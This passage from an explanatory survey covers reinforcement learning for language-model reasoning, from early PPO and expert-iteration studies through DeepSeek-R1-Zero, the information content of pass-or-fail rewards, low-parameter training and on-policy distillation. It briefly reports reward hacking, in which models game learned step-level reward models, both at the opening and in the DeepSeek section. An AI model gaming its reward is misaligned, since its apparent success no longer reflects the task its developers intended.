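The study nevertheless remains a standard citation for the weakness of rewards that arrive only at the end. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites it when calling that weakness "well recognised", but argues that a learned judge of individual steps is as open to gaming as any other reward model. It proposes checking intermediate steps with a program instead. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), others have replaced the human labels with the success rates of sampled continuations. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

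### PPO against a simpler loop

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, March 2024) was the most thorough of the early studies and appeared six months before o1. It compared several methods on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K. The basic reward was 1 for a correct final answer.

For PPO, they sampled 1,024 solutions at a time, four per question, and trained for 4,000 updates. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per question, discarded wrong and duplicate ones, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated this until the score stopped rising. They also tried a version of PPO with denser rewards, which gave extra reward for steps that matched a reference solution. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks the most probable token, followed by pass@96, the share of problems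 solved at least once in 96 attempts.

| Method | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B | Pass@96, 7B | Pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| PPO, reward for final answer | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| PPO, reward for steps as well | 43% | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |

Expert iteration, the simplest method, did best, and its accuracy levelled off after two rounds. The gains were much larger in models without supervised fine-tuning. PPO raised the 7B model from 5% to 32% and the 13B model from 3% to 41%, and expert iteration scored one point lower in both cases. But these models still scored lower than the ones trained only to imitate human solutions.

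Training also converged quickly. Starting from the fine-tuned models, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 sampled solutions. Havrilla and colleagues report that expert iteration needed at most about a million, though the figures in their appendix (five rounds, four samples per question and 7,000 questions) multiply to 140,000. When they cut the samples per question from 96 to four, expert iteration needed about as many solutions as PPO and lost only a few points of accuracy.

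They took this similarity as a sign that the models were probably drawing on existing knowledge instead of discovering new kinds of solution. When a network starts from random parameters, PPO often needs far fewer samples than methods that imitate successful attempts, but it had no such advantage here. The pass@96 results supported this view. PPO reached 77%, barely above the 76% reached by a model given only half as much supervised fine-tuning.

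Two attempts to improve exploration did not beat ordinary PPO. One started the model near the end of a human-written solution and gradually moved the starting point back. The other concentrated on questions where the model seemed to have most to learn. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that exploration was a major limit and that progress would require new ways to encourage it.

The finding was sound for these models and problems, but GSM8K left few new solutions for training to discover. Its problems take between two and eight calculations, and the fine-tuned 13B model could already solve 84% of them within 96 attempts. Havrilla and colleagues suspected that a harder dataset with longer solutions might give better results, at least for the method that worked backwards from a solution.

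### From DeepSeekMath to o1

*DeepSeekMath*, published a month earlier, had reported more encouraging results. DeepSeek continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter programming model on 500 billion tokens, including 120 billion from mathematical web pages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 82.9% on GSM8K and 46.8% on MATH. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised these scores to 88.2% and 51.7%. So even a model that had already learned from many worked solutions could gain about five points. But answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and most of the model's ability came from the earlier stages.

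OpenAI's o1 showed a much larger effect in September 2024. OpenAI reported that the model solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use a long chain of reasoning. However, it did not disclose the base model, the exact reward or the number of updates, so outsiders could not tell which factor had caused the improvement.

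### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek published many of those details in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code.

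The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy part of the reward came from checking final answers or running tests, and the format part came from checking that the model used the markers. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

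The data for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics questions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads, as well as programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. At each update, the model learned from 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took the most common of 16 answers. (The first version of the paper gave a final score of 71.0%.) Its answers grew throughout training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

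The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it did poorly on tasks such as open-ended writing. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, therefore combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models, which had seemed promising after the 2023 results, but reported that they had not worked. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step was correct. The reward models were also prone to reward hacking, and retraining them to counter it would have required more computation.

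Another failed attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Because text offers so many possible continuations, DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value network to judge partial answers, which DeepSeek found difficult to train well.

Reinforcement learning had also failed on smaller base models. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

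### Which differences mattered?

The successful run differed from the earlier ones in almost everything except the reward:

| Work | Starting model | Problems | Longest answer | Training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | 6B | Addition, common sense, grade-school maths | Under 2,048 tokens | 46 rounds on GSM8K | Correct answer |
| Le and colleagues | 0.77B | Introductory to competition programming | 512 tokens | Up to 10 epochs of imitation, then reinforcement learning | Unit tests |
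| Uesato and colleagues | 70B | Grade-school maths | 15 steps in one version | 5 rounds, 96 samples per question | Correct answer or reward model |
| Havrilla and colleagues | 7B and 13B | Grade-school maths | Under 4,096 tokens | 4,000 PPO updates, best after about 60,000 answers | Correct answer |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 7B | Grade-school and competition maths | 1,024 tokens | 64 samples per question | Reward model |
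| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 671B, 37B in use | Contest maths, code, science, logic | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | 10,400 updates, about 5.3 million answers | Correct answer or tests, plus format |

Researchers were already using a reward of 1 for a correct answer in 2022, so a checkable reward alone cannot explain why R1-Zero succeeded.

Controlled comparisons also make the choice of algorithm an unlikely explanation. Havrilla and colleagues found little difference between PPO and expert iteration. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning.

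The setting λ controls how strongly the final reward directly affects earlier tokens. At the default of 0.95, the effect shrinks by 5% with each token, so a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of it and otherwise depends on the value network's predictions. At 1.0, the effect does not shrink. The 0.95 default may have held back some early PPO runs on long answers, but it cannot explain why expert iteration, which has no such setting, also levelled off.

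Of the possible explanations, a stronger base model has the strongest evidence. Uesato and colleagues used essentially the same loop as STaR, but on a model more than ten times as large as STaR's GPT-J. Scored on its single most likely answer, the larger model improved from 45.7% to 63.6% on GSM8K, while GPT-J had improved from 3.1% to 10.7%. Their own comparison shows a larger difference because it compares STaR's single answers with a vote among 96 answers from the larger model. The failure of DeepSeek's smaller models and GPT-2's inability to start improving also suggest that the base model matters.

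This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the models had also learned from different data. A 13B Llama-2 gained no more from PPO after supervised fine-tuning than a 7B one did. Newer pretraining data may have mattered as much as size. DeepSeek says its base model had seen many examples of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these deliberately, but they may have taught the model habits that reinforcement learning then strengthened.

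The best evidence that the length limit mattered comes from a single run. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit after 8,200 updates, the model's accuracy and the length of its answers both jumped. DeepSeek attributes the jump to the new limit, but there was no second run with the old limit for comparison. A higher limit would have done little for a model solving problems that take only a few lines.

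More updates alone would probably not have made the early attempts succeed, because Havrilla and colleagues had already trained until accuracy stopped improving. They also needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 to keep the model from collapsing after about a hundred updates. DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, which let R1-Zero move much further from its starting point. It is unclear whether this looser constraint contributed to the result or a stronger model merely made it safe.

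The effect of harder problems is also a guess, since none of these studies varied difficulty while keeping everything else fixed. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. If it had that chance on every problem, 93% of 16-answer groups would include a correct one. Some problems were much harder than others, but the model still produced plenty of correct answers to learn from. The 7B Llama-2 solved only 5% of grade-school problems before fine-tuning, so on olympiad questions it would have produced almost no correct answers to reinforce.

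## How much can a model learn from one reward per answer?

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer. Next-token prediction gives a model something to learn from at every token, so many researchers saw reinforcement learning as a minor addition to pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, from its 5.3 million training answers, yet its score on AIME 2024 rose fivefold. The one-bit limit is real, but it applies to how much new information a model can learn from the rewards, and a strong base model may need very little to solve problems far more reliably. The limit still matters when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Since 2025, several developers have also used a stronger or more specialized model to score every token, which gives a much denser signal.

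### The cake and the cherry

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, made the best-known version of the argument at a machine-learning conference in 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). Unsupervised learning, in which a machine predicts some parts of its input from others, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

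The comparison came with estimates, which LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, showed again the following January:

| Part of the cake | Type of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | "Pure" reinforcement learning | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
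| Cake | Unsupervised or predictive learning | Any part of the input | Millions of bits |

LeCun cared about the quantity of information because he argued that the more a neural network has to predict, the larger it can be. The same slides quote Geoffrey Hinton on the human brain, which has about 10^14 connections but only about 10^9 seconds to adjust them. It would need about 100,000 constraints per second, and Hinton thought only the senses could supply that many.

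LeCun warned that the millions of bits from prediction were "unreliable". He said the slide was "not a jab at RL", which Facebook's own laboratory used. However, he thought that reinforcement learning without a model of the world worked in games but not really in the real world.

In February 2019, LeCun replaced the term "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", because the data itself provides the right answers in this kind of learning. LeCun (2019) kept the same estimates in slides presented that October. Next-token prediction is self-supervised, so the comparison also applies to language models. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert compares pretraining to the cake, supervised fine-tuning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry, but adds that reinforcement learning for agents may use more compute than the cherry suggests. LeCun's figure of millions of bits was for predicting video frames,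 so it does not apply to text. Once a model has learned the basics of language, a thousand tokens of text carry at most a few thousand bits.

Researchers at DeepMind answered the original slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture in a 2017 talk and described a method that rewards failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as if it had been the goal. This makes rewards more frequent, but a single pass-or-fail reward still carries at most one bit.

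### Counting the bits

The information in a reward depends on how hard the reward is to predict. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 1%, a success is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth just 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits. The number of tokens doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer rollout only spreads the same information more thinly:

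| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token, 100 tokens | Bits per token, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.0047 | 0.0000047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.00011 | 0.00000011 |

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these quantities with pretraining. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. If a model knows only how common each token is, it still has about 11 bits to learn from the next one. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when context makes much of the text predictable. In 2025, reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens for each reward, and Ord guesses a million for a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. By these figures, pretraining offers between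 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

Ord checked the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, assuming that the model has 10^12 parameters of about 30 bits each and trained on 10^13 tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, but only if a network can fill every bit of every parameter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times as much per token as a 10,000-token rollout can provide.

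Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, broke the comparison into two factors in a 2025 essay:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

Long rollouts mean fewer samples for the same compute. Patel mainly argued that each sample also carries less information for most of training. A model completing "The sky is" might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%. Being shown the right word would give the model −log₂ p, or 16.6 bits. If it instead guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right, it gets about 0.00018 bits per guess on average, and it would need around 100,000 guesses to find "blue".

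Patel also argued that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from one success in 100,000 attempts to near-certain success takes five such improvements, and a reward provides more than half a bit of information only during the last one. By this account, reinforcement learning works well only on a model that is already fairly good at the task. This fits the difficulty ranges developers now aim for when choosing questions.

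If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, seeing the right answer provides at least as much information on average as a verdict on a guess, because anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict. In Patel's count, a reward provides more information than the right answer once the success rate exceeds 50%, but only because the count averages over both verdicts for the reward and includes only the expected answer for supervised learning.

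In 2024 Karpathy wanted objective rewards in place of human preferences, but he remained unhappy with reinforcement learning after models began training on such rewards. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) sums up his view as "reinforcement learning is terrible (but everything else is much worse)". According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* (2025), he thought people learn in far more efficient ways that nobody had yet properly invented for machines, but he still expected reinforcement learning on language models to grow substantially. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company, who learned very little of what they know from the single bit of whether the first one succeeded.

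### How few parameters does the training need?

The claim that a model learns little because rewards carry few bits can be tested. A run of 200 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 512 questions as in the *DAPO* system, produces 1,638,400 answers. At no more than 1 bit per answer, the rewards provide at most 1.6 million bits, or about 205 kilobytes. At 1 bit per token, pretraining would provide as much from about a dozen novels. If the run teaches the model so little, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store what it learns.

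In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, and Thinking Machines Lab, a company that offers a service for training models, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model and adds a small trainable correction to each of its weight matrices, which are the tables that hold most of the parameters:

W′ = W + γBA

Here W is the original matrix, γ is a constant, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The width of B, called the rank, sets the number of trainable parameters. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

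"LoRA Without Regret" describes training the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with rewards for correct answers. Training only a rank-1 correction to the weights reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter. On MATH, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per answer, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 correction had about 3 million parameters to store them. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank corrections fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In a second experiment, with a Qwen model and a larger, harder set of problems, the model learned at almost the same pace at every rank as with full training and picked up the same habits of backtracking and checking its work.

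Schulman also gave a proof of the one-bit limit. In a REINFORCE update, the gradient of the rollout's log probability depends only on the model and on what it happened to write, so it contains no information about which answers earn rewards. All such information has to come through the advantage:

information in the update about the reward ≤ H(advantage)

If the advantage can take B values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of model size. The proof covers only policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict the results of its actions, such as the output of a program it runs, could learn much more from the same rollout.

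Several 2026 papers reduced the number of parameters further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built a correction from each matrix's own strongest directions and some fixed random matrices. Training sets only the weights of these random matrices, and all layers can share the same weights, so one number can be enough to adjust the whole model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning:

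| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. Training produced about 90,000 rewards, from four answers to each of 7,500 problems over three passes through the data. Most of the information in those rewards was therefore redundant or unnecessary. After training on harder problems, the same model's average score across six mathematics tests rose by 10 points with 13 trained parameters, 13 points with 196, and 15 points with all 7.6 billion.

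Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced the policy gradient with an even cruder procedure. They set one or a few parameters to trial values, had the model attempt 256 problems, and recorded only how many it solved. They then used a statistical model of the results to choose the next values to try. A count between 0 and 256 carries at most about 8 bits, so a typical run of about 400 trials yields at most about 3,200 bits. With four parameters, this search raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO.

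Small updates also have a theoretical use. A few bits can encode only a limited number of different updates, which leaves little room to memorize the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives guarantees about performance on new problems by compressing the update to as little as a single number.

### Few bits, well aimed

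The usual reply to the information argument is that a strong base model already knows how to do most of the task. It may have seen thousands of ways to approach a mathematics problem but choose a good one only occasionally. Picking one approach out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million about 20. Teaching a network a good approach it doesn't already know would take far more.

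Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. The untrained model's scores support this. It scores 76% in their GSM8K experiment but 88% in the published baseline they use for the harder training, so differences in the prompt or the grading can evidently account for much of the 15-point improvement from training 13 parameters. Such differences can't explain the gains on the harder tests so easily.

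Morris and colleagues also offer an explanation for why imitation needs more parameters. A written solution mixes useful reasoning with incidental choices of wording, and the model has to learn both because nothing in the text separates them. In reinforcement learning, wording that doesn't affect the reward is as common in successful answers as in failed ones, so its effects cancel out over many samples, while the effects of useful steps add up. However, the demonstrations in their comparison came from outside the model, and they note that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

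The results with tiny updates depend heavily on the base model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models generally needed only a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same score. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained at most 1.9 points from GRPO with up to four trained parameters. Even Qwen2.5-7B gained far more from larger updates, improving by 16.9 points on MATH-500 with 256 parameters and 28.5 with 81 million. A handful of random directions may not include a good one, so these gains don't prove that the larger updates stored more information. The rank-1 result is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning needs little capacity, because it used a Llama model and matched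 full training.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information affects the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically in mind, and models such as GPT-3 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning. The low-parameter experiments can't settle this, because they all used mathematics and tested models on the same kind of problem they had trained on.

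### Are the two kinds of bits comparable?

Bits measure how surprising something is, not how useful it is. A page of random letters carries 4.7 bits per letter, far more than ordinary prose, but a model can't learn anything useful from it. Web text has a milder version of this problem. Patel's example is a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". Training can't make the next word predictable, but the model is still updated on whatever word the writer chose. Late in pretraining, much of the remaining surprise comes from unpredictable details like this. Ord makes a similar point about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Success or failure at a task, by contrast, is nearly always relevant to that task.

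Patel added that even when training text explains how to do something, it usually leaves out the thinking involved, including how to notice and correct a mistake. A model can practise that thinking in its own rollouts. Ord and Patel therefore treated the count as an upper limit on how much a model learns, not as a measure of the value of what it learns, though both thought such a large gap probably had practical consequences.

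One consequence is that rewards alone are a slow way to teach a model facts it has never seen. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information. A model could learn it from a few repetitions in text, but a model with no idea of the number would need about 5 billion guesses on average to find it from pass-or-fail rewards. A more realistic example is a company's internal documents, which are absent from pretraining, so a model of any size can only guess what they contain.

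In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) found a case where a reward carrying few bits of information did lead to little learning. They created 1,877 artificial problems in which a model has to diagnose why a training run or a processor has failed, and a program that grades the diagnosis with partial credit. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct examples brought the score on the hard problems to 0.785. Fifteen GRPO updates raised the base model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314.

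A longer run did little more than the very short one of 15 updates. After 60 GRPO updates, the score had improved by 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, which is within the margin of error, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the errors that remained after supervised fine-tuning were systematic. The model repeated the same mistake in every answer to a question, so it had little to learn from under GRPO, even with partial credit.

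No general theory yet predicts when pass-or-fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists this as a basic unsolved question.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives a model much more feedback on each answer than a single reward does. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer, and another model, the teacher, scores every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitating a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games with a coach who grades every move.

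The usual score for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

with both probabilities conditioned on the text the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3. If they agree, it is zero. Averaged over the student's answers, the negative of this score is the KL divergence from student to teacher, so training pulls the student towards the teacher in the situations that the student actually gets into. A 10,000-token answer yields 10,000 scores instead of one.

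In one example, a student model had to say how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher model's probabilities penalized the tokens that began this wrong line of thought, but barely penalized the wrong final answer because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's report on Qwen3, in which an 8-billion-parameter model had already imitated a teacher's answers before further training:

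| Further training | AIME 2024 | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its replication, the company raised a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. It estimated that this took between a thirtieth and a ninth of the computation that continued imitation would have needed, not counting the computation used to create the teacher. Alibaba trained its large Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning in several stages, then used distillation for the small ones.

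Developers also use the method to combine several specialists into one model. Lambert describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, with separate teachers for areas such as mathematics, programming and search. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) did it for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained specialists for different domains, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Its previous model had then gone through a stage of reinforcement learning on all domains together. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, minimizing

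loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of each teacher. DeepSeek's stated reason was that training on mixed domains, like averaging the parameters of several specialists, often makes performance worse. The shortage of information in rewards was not the reason it gave.

Earlier systems usually scored only the token that the student sampled, which gives a noisy estimate of the divergence between student and teacher. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it compared the probabilities that the two models assign to every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so at 2 bytes per value, storing a teacher's output for a 32,000-token answer would take over 6 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the much smaller output of the network's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and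 Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls DeepSeek's report unusually explicit about this problem. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) used over 40 teachers for the last stage of its training.

Someone still has to produce a teacher that can do the task. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the training when checkable examples are scarce. They find that a single reward per answer is most useful for a strong model that can discover better behaviour by exploring, and that per-token scores are better for passing this behaviour on to a smaller model. DeepSeek's specialists fit this pattern, since each learned from rewards before it taught the final model.

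## Was training on human feedback really reinforcement learning?

Training on human feedback was reinforcement learning in its simplest form. The model wrote one answer, received one reward, and the episode ended. In 2023 and early 2024, several researchers pointed out that success at this did not show that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to make a long series of decisions. Their description of the training was correct, but it also fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose single "action" could contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Agents that use tools do make a series of decisions, so working out which decisions earned the reward is again a practical problem.

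### One action or many

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with a single step. As *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) defines it, the agent sees a randomly drawn context in each round, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on both. The action does not affect the next context. Picking one advertisement for each visitor to a website is roughly this kind of problem.

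A Markov decision process has many steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An early action affects which states come later, so a chess move may bring a benefit only 30 moves later. Credit assignment, or working out which of many actions caused the final reward, is a problem only in this multi-step setting.

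A language model's answer fits both descriptions:

| | Contextual bandit | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | The whole answer | The next token |
| Next state | None | The same text plus the new token |
| Reward | One for the answer | Zero until the last token, then one for the answer |
| Choices in a 20-token answer | One, among about 10^94 answers | Twenty, each among about 50,000 tokens |

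REINFORCE makes the same update whether the whole answer or each token is treated as an action, provided the baseline depends only on the prompt, because an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The updates differ only when an algorithm estimates the value of unfinished answers, as PPO does with its value network.

InstructGPT treated the whole response as one action in some places and each token as an action in others. Ouyang and colleagues called their setup a "bandit environment", which supplied a customer's prompt, took one response, returned a reward and ended the episode. Yet they trained the model with PPO and applied the KL penalty at every token. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) also uses both descriptions. It first defines each token as an action, then notes that later rewards are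 not discounted and that the episode ends with the finished answer, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit.

### REINFORCE against PPO

In February 2024, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues), a paper from researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued that judging unfinished answers was a waste of effort. Appending a token is deterministic, because the result is always the old text with that token at the end, whereas a robot cannot be sure where a step will take it. The reward model scores only the complete answer, and the only signal at earlier tokens is the KL penalty. Since nothing happens between the prompt and the finished answer that the model has to react to, the intermediate states can be dropped, leaving one prompt, one action (the whole answer) and one reward.

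If so, simpler algorithms should do as well as PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters to summarize posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. GPT-4 then compared their answers with reference answers. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer:

| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
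|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient with a value network | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to a prompt and, for each answer, uses the average reward of the others as the baseline.

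The two middle rows come closest to isolating the effect of treating the answer as one action or many, although they also use different baselines. Treating the whole answer as one action did slightly better in all three tests, by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. The much larger gap between PPO and the plain policy gradient had other causes. PPO normally relies partly on its value network's predictions to reduce noise, and the less it relied on them, the higher the reward it reached. DeepSeek later found that PPO on mathematics also needed this setting changed. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off did no harm.

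Ahmadian and colleagues attributed these results to the strong starting model. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already concentrated the probability on a few tokens at each step, so updates were less noisy than in games or robotics and PPO's safeguards were rarely needed. That may not hold for longer runs, since clipping limits mattered a great deal in training the reasoning models of 2025. The PPO result on Llama looks unusually weak. The PPO-trained model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO, so part of the gap may come from a PPO run that went wrong.

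### The best policy under a KL penalty

Another argument against calling RLHF reinforcement learning concerns what the training aims for. RLHF maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, and the policy that does this best has an exact formula. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

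where the sum runs over all possible answers. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The values π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, makes them a distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

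Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

Suppose the reference model has only three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
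| A | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | almost 0% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 31.5% | 0.04% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 25.9% | 99.96% |

With β at 0.5, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by 7.4. Training is meant to make good answers more common and bad ones rarer, but the reference model could already produce all of them. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley noticed that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, the reward acts as evidence, and π* is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time, even with a perfect reward and a complete search. They also cited methods that fit a model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning and get comparable results. In their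 view, matching the target distribution explained RLHF's success better than maximizing reward did, and reinforcement learning was a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

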